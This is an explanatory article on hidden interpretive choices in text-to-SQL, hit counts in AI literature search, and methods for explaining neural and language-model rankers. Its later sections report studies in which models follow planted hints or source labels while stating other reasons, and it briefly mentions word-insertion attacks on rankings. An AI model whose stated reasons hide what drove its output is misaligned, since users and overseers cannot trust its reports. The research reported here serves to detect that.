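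The researchers took the choices from questions that models had failed on BIRD and Spider, another standard benchmark, and applied them to new queries on 12 databases. Automatic checks left 307 sets. Two of the researchers then reviewed these without seeing any model's answers, and kept a set only if a reasonable analyst could have meant either interpretation. They also dropped the types of choice that the benchmarks' own queries almost always settle in the same way. This left 204 sets, which cover these choices:

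- whether to average individual rows or groups (61 sets)
- whether to count rows or distinct things, such as accounts (47)
- whether a cutoff includes the cutoff value itself (42)
- whether to include missing values (29)
- whether to return all tied results (24)
- whether "without" means that no record has a property or that some record lacks it (1)

The researchers prompted the models to state any important assumption they made about what the request left open, and to provide SQL for other interpretations. They ran every query to check its result and used a judge model to decide whether the explanation stated the assumption.

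When a request specified the interpretation, the models answered correctly in 80–98% of the sets. They did much worse at pointing out the choice of interpretation when the request left it open, doing so in 38–70% of all 204 sets. Sometimes they mentioned the choice but gave only one figure, which warns the user but leaves them to ask for the other. Even in the sets where a model had answered both specific requests correctly, it often returned only one interpretation for the open request. Sonnet returned both in 58% of these sets, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Haiku in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%.

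These are mostly failures to report, because the models computed a missed interpretation correctly in 72–94% of cases when asked for it alone. The researchers also drew five queries per request from each model for 55 of the sets, and no model's five queries covered both interpretations in more than 14 sets. But a single response from Sonnet with an explanation covered both in 34.

Ambiguity about ties was the hardest kind to get reported. Sonnet returned both interpretations in only one of the 22 tie sets it could compute, compared with 68% of the sets about averaging rows or groups. A request for the "top 10" films doesn't specify how to handle ties, and the only sign of the choice in the query is the word LIMIT. In one set, including every film tied with the tenth increased the result from ten films to 72.

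These percentages do not measure how often silent choices occur in everyday use, because the researchers selected artificial requests that involved a choice. The prompt also asked for assumptions and alternatives, which the prompts in many real systems may not do. Judging what a reasonable analyst could mean is subjective, but the result does not depend on that judgment. Without the human review, the models returned both interpretations in 11–48% of the sets they could compute.

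### Why benchmarks miss the problem

Standard benchmarks accept one answer per question, so a model cannot earn credit for reporting that it chose between interpretations. Xu and colleagues found 156 questions in BIRD's development set, about a tenth of the total, where another interpretation would change the answer. On 79 such questions where both interpretations were valid, accepting either answer raised the four models' accuracy from 25% to 57%.

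The accepted answer depends partly on who wrote the question. When a question asks for the highest or lowest value, more than 90% of the queries written specifically for BIRD and Spider return one row. Spider also imported 247 such questions from two older datasets. Only 21 of their queries return one row, and the rest usually return every tied row. A model that learns one convention could be marked wrong on questions that follow the other.

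Benchmarks also contain plain mistakes. Jin, Choi and colleagues, in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, report an error rate of 52.8% in BIRD, counting ambiguous questions as errors. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, attribute more than two thirds of apparent model failures on three benchmarks to flawed labels. They also propose that a system decline to answer when automatic checks leave doubt about its query. This would help with wrong queries, but if a system silently chose one interpretation of an ambiguous question, its query would pass the checks because it is correct under that interpretation.

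### Deciding first whether a request is open

Xu and colleagues reduced the number of unreported choices with a method they call Decide-Then-Answer:

1. The model lists the possible interpretations of the request and writes each one out as a full request.
2. If there is only one, the model answers it as usual. If there are several, it answers up to four in separate calls.
3. The system runs all the queries, drops any that fail and merges identical results.
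4. The user sees one answer, a note on what the request left open, and the other answers.

For the film request, the user would see the average of the daily prices, with the other figures beside it. Separate calls suit the models, which can usually compute an interpretation once someone has spelled it out.

Decide-Then-Answer's headline improvement is 29 to 63 percentage points over a system that gives a single answer. The 63 comes from the researchers' own request sets, where a single query can never return both interpretations, so the single-answer system was bound to score zero. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary prompt that allows several queries. Against that prompt, on 111 open requests, Decide-Then-Answer raised the number with both interpretations from 64 to 78 for Sonnet and from 47 to 62 for GPT-6 Sol, and the models' answers to specific requests did not become less accurate.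 The method needed about two and a half model calls per request instead of one, and it found an open choice in 10–14% of requests that had already specified an interpretation.

Some commercial systems ask the user a clarifying question instead. In a simulation, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking. But the simulated user always recognised the intended interpretation, and real people may not. Someone who asked for "the average price per day" may not know whether they wanted each film or each day to count equally.

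Another approach, *AtomSQL* (Mazumder, Desai and colleagues, 2026), runs a question through several text-to-SQL models, splits their queries into small parts such as conditions and averages, and highlights the parts on which the models disagree. The user sees each alternative in words and selects one. This directs attention to the right part of the query, but only when the models differ. All four of Xu and colleagues' models averaged the daily prices, so comparing their main answers would not have shown the user that there was a choice to make.

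### Searches that have no exact query to restate

Some searches have no query that a system could translate in full. Academic search tools increasingly combine keyword search with semantic search, which compares embeddings of the request and of each paper. The keyword part usually has an exact query, and Web of Science Smart Search, for example, displays the one it ran. But these tools rarely show what happens in the semantic part, according to *When AI Search Makes Up the Query Input* (Tay, 2026).

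In a technique called HyDE, a language model writes an imaginary passage that might answer the question, and the system searches for papers whose embeddings are close to that of the passage. The passage can help the search even if its facts are wrong. Displaying it would show users accurately how the system searched, but it might look strange, and readers might mistake it for a finding.

The number of results is also harder to interpret. A Boolean search joins keywords with operators such as AND and OR, and each paper either satisfies the query or doesn't. The database keeps a list of the papers that contain each word. If "religious" appears in papers 1, 2, 5 and 8 and "speeches" in papers 2, 5 and 9, a search for both finds papers 2 and 5, so the hit count is exactly two. *The Case of the Vanishing Hit Count* (Tay, 2025) explains that researchers use this number for guidance. A query that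 returns millions of hits may be too broad, and one that returns none may be too narrow.

Even an exact count depends on how the query is worded. A DTS Library guide describes two searches of JSTOR, a collection of academic publications, for work on religious language in presidents' speeches. Three search terms joined by AND give 263 results, while the same request typed as a sentence, still in keyword mode, gives over 21,000. Each count is correct for its own query, which is a good reason to show the query next to the count.

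Semantic search has no such boundary between matches and non-matches, because every paper has some degree of similarity to the request. Suppose five papers have similarities of 0.86, 0.81, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.35. A cutoff of 0.80 gives two hits, and a cutoff of 0.75 gives four. Nothing in the request determines the right cutoff, and comparing the request with every paper in a large collection would be slow. Most systems therefore return a fixed number of the most similar papers, such as 100, and many use a fast approximate method that can miss some of the closest ones. When such a system reports 100 results, that number is a setting and doesn't measure the size of the literature.

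In a test search described in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?* (Tay, 2026), JSTOR's new Dynamic Search displayed 52 results, labelled as selected from 10,526. Tay thinks the larger number is most likely the pool of candidates that the system gathered before ranking them, although it looks like a hit count. If so, it does not mean that 10,526 papers are relevant or that the request was too broad.

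Tools that use a language model to assess papers one by one produce another kind of count, which may be the number of papers the model assessed before it reached a time limit or the number it judged relevant before it stopped. One of them, Undermind, also estimates what share of the relevant papers it has found. In Tay's 2025 example, the estimate was 66%, so extending the search could be worthwhile.

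A tool that mixes keyword and semantic search could at least report its keyword query, how many candidates each method contributed and where it cut off the list. The cutoff can also affect sorting, which may apply only to the papers already retrieved. Sorting works this way in Keenious, a literature search tool, according to its help page. The paper at the top of a list sorted by date may therefore not be the newest on the topic.

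## How can a document's rank be explained from outside the ranking model?

A tool can describe an older ranking formula almost as exactly as it can describe an SQL query. TF-IDF, for example, adds up points for each time a query word occurs in a document, with more points for rarer words. The tool could show that an article got four points for "rail" and six for "strikes".

A neural ranker's score does not break down into named parts. DRMM, a ranker from 2016, compares the query's words with the document's, counts how many pairs fall into each band of similarity, and feeds the counts to a neural network that returns a single score. Dense retrievers, which semantic search tools use, score a document by how similar its embedding is to the query's.

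Looking inside the model can also mislead. Rankers based on BERT, an early language model, have attention weights that seem to measure how much each word matters. Anand and colleagues describe a study in which common words such as "the" got as much attention as other words, even though removing them did not affect the quality of the ranking. In another study, attention weights were negatively correlated with a second measure of the words' importance. Many researchers therefore ignore the ranker's internals and study how its output depends on its input.

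### Word weights from altered copies of a document

EXS, Singh and Anand's search engine, explains one result at a time. It needs the query, the document and a ranker that will score any text it is given. It then takes four steps:

1. Make 2,000 copies of the document, each with some words removed at random.
2. Have the ranker score every copy.
3. Label each copy as relevant or irrelevant. In the simplest version, a copy is relevant if it scores higher than the last document on the results page.
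4. Fit a linear surrogate model, which gives each word a weight and predicts a copy's label from the sum.

A word gets a large weight in the document's favour if copies of the document without that word tend to drop off the first page. For a news article that DRMM ranked first for "Rail Strikes", the words in its favour included "strike", "unrest" and "walkouts", while "jimmy" counted against it. EXS draws these weights as a bar chart, but it could also show a sentence: "This article is on the first page mainly because it contains 'strike', 'unrest' and 'walkouts'."

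EXS explains why one article ranks above another by using the lower article's score as the cutoff in step 3. In the rail example, the words "railway" and "union" accounted for the higher rank.

The weights describe the surrogate model, which may imitate the ranker poorly. A linear model can't represent the effect of a word that matters only when another word is also present, and the copies, with words missing at random, are unlike the texts on which the ranker was trained. Anand and colleagues point out that the EXS paper tested neither the explanations nor the surrogate's accuracy, and they advise caution about conclusions drawn from word weights that haven't been rigorously evaluated. Weights can also depend on arbitrary settings. Anand and colleagues describe a method that compares each document with a "blank" one, and its weights changed with the choice of blank.

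### Words for what the ranker took the query to mean

*Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling* (Singh and Anand, 2018) describes a second method, which explains a whole list of results at once. The method starts from only the query and the ranked list. It looks for a few extra words that, when added to the query, would make a simple word-counting ranker produce the same order.

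If the neural ranker puts document A above document B, a word supports this preference when the simple ranker scores it higher in A than in B. The method takes 1,000 characteristic words from the retrieved documents and computes how strongly each one supports each preference. It then selects up to ten words, one at a time, each time choosing the word that puts the most additional pairs in the neural ranker's order.

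Singh and Anand illustrate the idea with two rankers that return different pages for "afghan flag". The words that explain the first ranking are "war", "america", "conflict", "soldier" and "defeat", and those for the second include "pole", "mast" and "anthem". The first system could show the user the message "These results treat your search as being about war."

Singh and Anand's actual results are harder to interpret, and it is easy to find a plausible explanation for a vague list of words. For "afghanistan flag", the words for DRMM were "US", "official", "inscription", "time", "transit", "dave" and "november". Singh and Anand attribute them to DRMM's training on a news collection from 2004, when American troops were fighting in Afghanistan. But the collection is named after a 2004 research competition, and its articles were published before the 2001 invasion.

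### Measuring agreement with the ranker's order

Singh and Anand evaluate an explanation by its fidelity, which is how closely the order that follows from the explanation agrees with the ranker's order. They measure it with Kendall's tau:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

For example, a ranker orders four documents A, B, C, D, and the simple ranker with the extra words orders them A, C, B, D. The two orders agree on five of the six document pairs and disagree on B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

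Some studies instead report the share of pairs in the right order, which is 5/6 ≈ 0.83 in this example. Guessing gets half the pairs right, so a share of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of 0. Neither measure accounts for where a disagreement occurs, so swapping the first two results lowers either score as much as swapping the last two, although most searchers care far more about the top results.

### Rules of good ranking

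Researchers have long proposed rules that a good ranking should follow. Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, tested whether 20 such rules could account for the preferences of neural rankers. Given a query and two documents, each rule prefers one of the documents or neither. Some of the rules are:

- If the documents are about equally long, prefer the one with more occurrences of the query words.
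- If the query words occur equally often in both, prefer the shorter document.
- Prefer the document in which the query words are close together.
- Prefer the document whose words are more similar in meaning to the query words.

The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from the rules' preferences which document the ranker had ranked higher. The rules that contribute most to the predictions serve as the explanation. For DRMM's results on "counterfeiting money", these were the rules about closeness, so a search system could tell the user, "This article ranks higher mainly because 'counterfeiting' and 'money' are closer together in it."

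Völske and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of document pairs that the explanation put in the same order as the ranker, so random guessing would score 0.5. Fidelity was lowest for a ranker based on BERT, at 0.54, and highest for a classical formula called PL2, at nearly 0.80. The highest score for a neural ranker was 0.72. These scores are equivalent to Kendall's tau values of roughly 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. The rankers are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons for the failures are still instructive.

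The forest predicted well when the ranker's scores for two documents were far apart and poorly when they were close. Many of the rules also rarely applied. The rule about occurrences applies only when two documents' lengths differ by at most 10%, which was true of about 7% of pairs. When the researchers added the preferences of other classical formulas as extra rules, fidelity rose above 0.99 for the classical formulas but only moderately for the neural rankers. The neural rankers evidently used something that neither the rules nor the formulas captured, so the strictness of the rules' wording can't be the whole problem.

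### Why agreement does not show that the reasons are right

PL2 matches only the exact words of the query. Yet when it gave two articles very different scores, two versions of the rule about similar meanings were among the three most useful for predicting which one it ranked higher. The explanation "This article ranks higher because its words are similar in meaning to your query" would be false, because PL2 cannot recognise similar words. The rule probably works because articles that use a query word often use related words too. Völske and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can succeed for reasons incidental to the ranker's criteria.

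Singh and Anand could measure this problem because they also tested their method on rankers whose workings they knew. One of these rankers uses a technique called RM3 to add ten words to the query, then scores documents with the longer query. A correct explanation would list the added words. The table shows how many of the listed words were correct and the average tau for the top ten documents.

| How the method chose its words | Correct words | Tau |
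|---|---|---|
| From the order of the top ten only | 13% | 0.96 |
| Also from pairs further down the ranking | 58% | 0.50 |
| Also after testing the words on the ranker | 87% | 0.58 |

The explanations that agreed best with the ranker's order were the least correct. For the query "atypical squamous cells", the added words included "tumor", "lesion", "spindle" and "fibroblast". The explanation chosen from the top ten documents was "medicine", "fibroblast", "positive", "cytoplasm", "clear", "different" and "damage". Only "fibroblast" was correct. Ten documents form only 45 pairs, so with 1,000 words to choose from, many different sets of words will reproduce their order.

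Even the right words don't give exactly the same order as the original ranker, because the simple ranker weighs words differently. The most correct explanations had a tau of only 0.58.

The large improvement in the last row came from experiments in which the researchers added candidate words to documents or removed them, and kept the words that changed the ranker's score most. This method requires access to the ranker's scores as well as its order, but it tests whether a word affects those scores, not just whether it helps to predict the ranking. The reasons a language model gives for its own judgements need a similar test.

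### The smallest change that would move a document

*CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) uses such experiments as explanations. Given a query, a document and a cutoff such as the top ten, the tool looks for the smallest set of sentences whose removal would push the document below the cutoff. This is a counterfactual explanation because it describes how the document would have ranked if its text had been different.

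CREDENCE removes each sentence on its own, then every pair, then every group of three, rescoring the document with the ranker each time. Within each group size, it starts with the sentences that contain the most query words. In the paper's example, an article claiming that vaccines contain microchips ranks third for "covid outbreak". Removing any one sentence leaves it in the top ten, but removing both the first and last sentences drops it to 11th. An explanation for the user could read, "This article would not be in the top ten without two sentences that mention 'covid' and 'outbreak'."

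The tool can also change the query. Adding "5G" moves the article to second place, and adding "5G microchip" moves it to first. The tool can instead find a similar document that ranks lower, in this case a near copy of the article that lacks the words "covid" and "outbreak" and is not in the top ten.

CREDENCE has already run the ranker on the altered text and recorded the result, so these statements don't depend on a surrogate model that could be wrong and don't need to be checked with Kendall's tau. But each statement covers only one change, and removing two other sentences might have had the same effect. CREDENCE tries sentences with query words first, so a user who requests one explanation will tend to get one about query words, even if the ranker also responds to other things. The search can also be slow, because each combination of sentences requires another run of the ranker, and a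 document with 20 sentences has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Counterfactual explanations also help people who want to manipulate rankings. Anand and colleagues describe attacks that use the same principle, moving a document far up or down the list by adding or replacing a few words.

### Rankers that score only the sentences they show

Another approach is to build the ranker so that part of the explanation is true by design. In *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand, 2021), a selector scores every sentence in a document for the query and keeps the 20 with the highest scores. A BERT ranker then scores the document from those sentences alone. The system can show them to the user with the statement "The ranker scored this document using only these sentences."

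Selecting sentences before ranking is more faithful than highlighting them afterwards, because the ranker never receives the other sentences. They could have affected which sentences were selected, but not the ranker's score. Even with this restriction, the system ranked about as well as a BERT ranker that reads the beginning of each document. It did slightly better on one of three collections and slightly worse on the other two.

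The selected sentences can reveal mistakes. For the query "how long to hold bow in yoga", one version of the system ranked a page about archery fifth, and its top selected sentence was about pulling a hunting bow. In another test, Leonhardt and colleagues added the sentence "THIS IS A BUG" to every relevant document in the training and test data. The ranker learned to detect this sentence, and the selector gave it the highest score in nearly all cases, so anyone who read the explanations would have noticed the problem.

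The selector can also miss the relevant sentence. For the claim "Commodore is ranked above a rear admiral", a version that kept five sentences left out the only relevant one in the article on rear admirals, and the article ranked 23rd. The five sentences still faithfully explain that rank, but a user would have to open the article to find out what was missing.

Leonhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the ranker may use only some of the sentences it receives. With 20 sentences, this leaves much of the decision unexplained. Selecting fewer makes the explanation more specific, but the rankings get worse below a certain number, which depends on document length. They also had 80 people judge documents from the selected sentences, and present the participants' accuracy as evidence of faithfulness. That accuracy is better evidence that the sentences represent the document well, since people could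 judge a document correctly from sentences that the ranker had ignored.

### Labelled features inside dense retrievers

More recent studies look inside the ranking model. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of the dense retriever SimLM, and a language model labelled each feature based on the passages that activated it most. An explanation lists the features of the query and the passage. For a question about when the womb rises during pregnancy, the matching features included "Uterine anatomy and health significance" and "Growth and development in various contexts", although the passage uses "uterus", not "womb".

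To find out how much of each embedding the features capture, the researchers rebuilt the embeddings from their features and ranked the passages again. With about 32 active features per text, the new order had a Spearman correlation (which also runs from −1 to 1) of 0.93 with the original. But on the same 2019 test queries, a standard measure of the quality of the first ten results fell from 0.71 to 0.59, so the top results can change a lot even when the two orders agree well over a long list.

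Using 128 features raised the correlation to 0.96 and the quality to 0.66, but made the features harder to interpret. When a language model had to pick out the one passage out of ten that did not activate a feature, its accuracy was 86% with 32 features and 76% with 128.

Park and colleagues also showed people a query, two passages and the labelled features, and asked which passage SimLM had ranked higher. Participants were right 90–94% of the time. However, they could also read the passages, and in two of the three conditions only one of the two passages was in the top 1,000, so the answer may often have been obvious without an explanation.

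The features can also replace the embedding. Park and colleagues built a second retriever that scores passages only by the features they share with the query, so those features and their contributions account for the whole score. On a scale where 1 means that the right passage always comes first, this retriever scored 0.37, compared with 0.41 for SimLM and 0.18 for BM25, a classical formula. The labels remain a weak point, since the matching features for "when does the fall start" included "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends" as well as "Solstices and equinoxes define seasonal cycles".

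Labels can also be too general to explain anything. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) compare a question about Karl Marx's account of profit with a passage on surplus value. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the two shared a feature labelled "Detailed explanations of concepts", which fits countless passages. Cai and colleagues had a language model write a summary of each training document, a description of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers about it. They trained small networks to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's embedding, and looked for features that the query shared with the document or with any of the predictions. For the Marx passage, they found features labelled "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution".

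The last two features appeared only in the predictions, so the researchers needed to check whether they were related to the retriever's score. They erased the shared features from the document's original embedding and recomputed the score, which fell on average in all seven collections they tested. Some drop was likely because they had chosen features that the query and the document had in common. A more informative result is that erasing the same number of the ordinary autoencoder's features lowered the score less. Erasing features that the document did not share with the query raised the score.

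This is stronger evidence than agreement on order, because the researchers changed the embedding and measured the effect on the score. But they erased the features as a set, so the test does not show how much "Surplus value and capitalist profit" contributed on its own, or whether that label is right. Cai and colleagues warn that labels may be too broad. Their method also requires access to the embeddings, so it cannot explain the results of a search service that returns only a ranked list.

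Both studies are recent, but they explain older retrievers. SimLM dates from 2023, and e5-large, which Cai and colleagues used for their explanations, dates from 2022. The methods also don't carry over directly to rerankers that process the query and document together, because these rerankers don't produce separate embeddings whose features could be compared.

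## Do a language model's stated reasons reflect how it judged a document?

Many of the rerankers that process the query and the document together are language models, so they can generate reasons in ordinary sentences. A search tool might show the user, "This page is relevant because it mentions a splint for a jammed finger." How much this reveals about the ranking depends on which model generated the sentence and when.

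| Who writes the reason | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model that sees only the query and the document | How the document relates to the query | How the ranker works |
| The reranker, before it scores the document | Text that the model had in front of it when it scored | Whether the points in that text affected the score |
| The reranker, after it scores the document | How the model justifies its score | Whether the justification matches the cause |

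### A reason from a model that never saw the ranker

*Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (Rahimi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents GenEx, a model that describes in a few words which aspect of a query a document covers. For the query "Obamacare" and a page about an additional tax, a good explanation would be "impacts on medicare tax". Its training data came mostly from Wikipedia, with an article's title as the query, a section as the document and the section's heading as the explanation. GenEx avoids only exact repeats of the query's words, so it wrote "obsessive" for a page about "OCD".

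Three people judged each of 75 query-document pairs, comparing GenEx's phrases with keywords from two other methods. The majority preferred GenEx for 73% of pairs and TextRank, which picks out a document's central words, for 20%. In the comparison with LIME, the surrogate-model method behind EXS, the majority preferred GenEx for 50% of pairs and LIME for 32%.

These percentages measure how plausible the explanations seemed to judges, who saw the query, the document and the explanations but nothing about the ranker. GenEx gets no information about the ranker either, so it would generate the same phrase whether a page ranked first because of its content, its popularity or a bug.

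A less faithful explanation can be the more attractive one. In one example, the query was "diversity" and the document was a report about women scientists at Oxford. GenEx wrote "women s career development", while LIME's explanation was just "diversity". LIME was explaining a TF-IDF ranker, which counts query words, so "diversity" was probably the correct reason the report ranked well, but it gave the searcher no new information.

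In another of the paper's studies, people picked the right document 91% of the time when they had explanations as well as snippets, and 66% of the time with snippets alone. But the researchers had prepared those explanations themselves, so the study shows that good explanations help people choose, without testing the ones GenEx generates. People rated the relevance of GenEx's own phrases to the documents at 3.1 out of 5.

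### A reason written after the score

Ferraretto, Laitz and colleagues (2023), in *ExaRanker*, trained a reranker to write "true" or "false" and then an explanation. The ranking score comes from the probability of that first word. Because the model writes the explanation afterward, the explanation cannot affect the score, and ExaRanker normally skips it to save time. The explanation might still be accurate if the same internal information led to both it and the score, but nothing ensures this. Ferraretto and colleagues do not claim their method makes the ranker interpretable, because they did not check whether the explanations were correct.

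The training data also encouraged justification after the fact. GPT-3.5 wrote 30,000 explanations to train ExaRanker, and the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the correct label each time because this led to better ones.

Such an explanation can still expose a mistake. ExaRanker rejected a passage that answers the question "what medium do radio waves travel through". Its explanation was that the passage is about electromagnetic waves and how they travel through empty space. A reader who knows that radio waves are electromagnetic can see the judgement is wrong, even if the model made the mistake for some other reason.

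*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which a model judges a document relevant and then has to support its verdict with exact excerpts. The user can check whether the excerpts support the verdict, but the excerpts don't show how the model reached it, as with a citation in a generated answer.

### Switching the reasoning off

When a reranker reasons before it scores a passage, researchers can test whether the reasoning affects the score by removing it. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained rerankers on about 386,000 examples in which a stronger model had reasoned about a passage and concluded "true" or "false". The rerankers learned to do the same, and their score is the probability of "true" relative to "false". To switch the reasoning off, the researchers replaced it with a fixed sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished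 thinking."

The table shows the quality of the first ten results on a scale from 0 to 100. MS MARCO has ordinary web search questions, and BRIGHT has queries that need more reasoning to match with a document.

| Model size (parameters) | MS MARCO, reasoning on | MS MARCO, off | BRIGHT, on | BRIGHT, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.9 | 56.7 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3 billion | 57.8 | 58.3 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
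| 7 billion | 57.4 | 58.8 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

Reasoning clearly helped only the smallest model, and only on BRIGHT. The largest model ranked better without it on both benchmarks. Rerankers that were never trained to reason did even better at every size, and the largest of them scored 62.4 and 31.0 on the two benchmarks.

The largest model could therefore rank documents well without reasoning, but reasoning pushed its scores to extremes. On one set of test queries, almost none of its scores were between 0.1 and 0.9 after reasoning, compared with 21% with the reasoning off.

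In one example, the query is "how to help a jammed finger", and the passage compares jammed and broken fingers and mentions that a splint may help with either. The model's reasoning describes the passage as "somewhat relevant" but concludes "true" because the passage only has to be relevant, not complete. The passage scored 0.999, compared with 0.810 with the reasoning off and 0.374 from the reranker that had never learned to reason. "Somewhat relevant" describes the passage accurately but would mislead a user about its score. A passage that fully answered the question could score hardly any higher, so the model has little basis for ranking it first.

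Jedidi and colleagues also had the model reason eight times about each passage and averaged the scores. This produced more scores in the middle of the range and raised ranking quality to 59.2 on MS MARCO and 30.7 on BRIGHT, which supports their view that extreme scores were the problem. Averaging also makes the score harder to explain, because a tool that displayed one of the eight reasoning texts would show only part of what produced it.

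Extreme scores do less harm when the task is only to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. The 7-billion-parameter model did this better with reasoning than without on four of five test sets. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) likewise found that a reasoning reranker generally made better relevance judgements than rerankers that don't reason.

### The same verdict with a different score

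Larger models have the same weakness. In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. After training, the models almost always ranked documents better when they scored them directly than when they reasoned first.

They also trained a model to write its verdict, then its reasons, then its verdict again. The two verdicts were identical, but writing the reasons changed the probabilities behind them. On one test set, ranking quality was 72.7 using the first verdict's probabilities and 68.2 using the second's. On BRIGHT, it fell from 22.0 to 19.5.

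Chen and colleagues suggest that text is too coarse to express the small differences in relevance that a ranking depends on. They tried several fixes, including reinforcement learning, which made the reasoning models' verdicts about as accurate as those from direct scoring, but their rankings were still worse. Other training methods may still produce rankings as good as direct scoring does. If Chen and colleagues are right, written reasons are a poor way to explain close decisions, such as the order of the chair yoga pages whose scores differed by less than 0.1.

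These experiments show that the presence of the text matters, but they don't show that the model used the points in it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a stricter test. It inserts errors into a model's reasoning and measures how they affect what the model writes next. If the errors make no difference, the model was not relying on that part of its reasoning. The paper concludes that the difficulty of the task affects how much the reasoning matters.

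*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that studies have found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but that models often continue to reason long after they have settled on an answer. Jedidi and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since removing the reasoning did the most harm to the smallest model on the harder queries. A large model's reasons for judging an easy passage as it did therefore deserve more suspicion.

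### Planting an influence

To test for omissions in a model's stated reasoning, researchers add something that should not matter, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether the model mentions it when it changes the result. Removing the reasoning cannot reveal such omissions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues used hidden cues this way and found that models often followed the cues but gave other reasons. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a 2025 study, by a different Chen and colleagues, in which models trained to reason mentioned the hints they had relied on less than 20% of the time.

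Marioriyad and colleagues tested language models as judges, planting labels for a text's source as well as its date. The judges tended to prefer texts labelled as written by an expert, then by a human, then by a language model, with texts labelled as of unknown origin last. The share of their stated reasons that mentioned the source was usually zero and rarely above 2%. A search reranker that sees a web page's author, date and site name may respond to them in the same way.

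This kind of test detects only the influences that researchers think to plant. A model may also mention a date that had no effect on its choice, so a mention does not prove that the stated reason was a real one.

Some researchers look inside the model for influences that its stated reasons leave out. They may use a probe, a simple classifier that makes predictions from the model's internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a planted hint. The probes did as well as a language model that read the complete reasoning afterwards. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues translated a model's internal activity at each step of its reasoning into words. They then trained a classifier on features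 of the resulting text to detect where the stated reasoning becomes unfaithful.

### Predicting the next judgement

An accurate reason should also help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a reranker scored the jammed finger passage highly because it mentions a splint, deleting the sentence about the splint should lower the passage's score.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual test. A person or another model sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, predicts the new answer, and then predicts again after reading the explanation. If 70 of 100 predictions are right without the explanation and 78 are right with it, the explanation has raised accuracy by eight percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which tests both people and models as predictors, notes that a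 misleading explanation can lower accuracy.

Most earlier tests used planted hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and changed the prompts to find its causes. For example, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 answers. A reader who knew that the names caused the error could have predicted this drop in errors.

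Karvonen and colleagues then had another model predict which changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour, and gave it one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity. It predicted no better with any of the tools than from the conversation alone, and predictors from two other companies did no better. The tools' output usually described both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. These results are a reason for caution about translating a model's internals into words, although the researchers did not test Wang and colleagues' method.

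The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour, with mixed results. Training worked better when models only had to predict whether a specific change to the prompt would alter their behaviour. These models improved on new kinds of cases, including planted hints. But as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with access to the model can make the change and see what happens. A search tool has that access, so it can delete the sentence about splints and score the passage again, as CREDENCE does. This is more reliable than asking the model whether the sentence mattered.

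### Reasons for a whole ranking

Some rerankers compare all the candidates at once and explain the whole order, so readers can count how many results the explanation covers. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that choose short videos for a user. Gemini 3.6 Flash received a caption for every video, while an 8-billion-parameter model received only short codes, whose meaning it had learned partly from records of what people watched.

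The two models ranked the videos about equally well. On average, Gemini's reasons named 97% of the ten videos in its ranking, while the other model's named 30%.

The reasons the second model gave were often wrong. It justified one first choice by calling the video a summary of a novel whose title appeared nowhere in the data, when the video was about a different novel. It had learned to give reasons by imitating Gemini, whose input included the captions and which video the user had liked. Its later training rewarded only the ranking. Even so, its reasons could be persuasive. Another language model compared the two models' reasons for 100 users. It consistently preferred Gemini's claims about the videos for 66 users and the second model's for none. But it preferred the second model's arguments for ranking one video above another for 50 users and Gemini's for none.

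The 97% measures coverage, not faithfulness, since Gemini could describe every video correctly and still have ranked them for other reasons. Tang and colleagues do not assume that the stated reasons caused either ranking. They suggest ranking with the codes and then writing explanations from the captions of the top videos. This would correct the descriptions, but like GenEx's phrases, they would not explain why the model chose those videos.

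Writing out the order may make a ranking worse because it can distort the model's internal judgements, as Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) argue in *RE³RANK*. In their system, one model writes reasoning about the candidate documents and a second model reads it. The system then scores each document by how much attention it receives from two of the second model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on.

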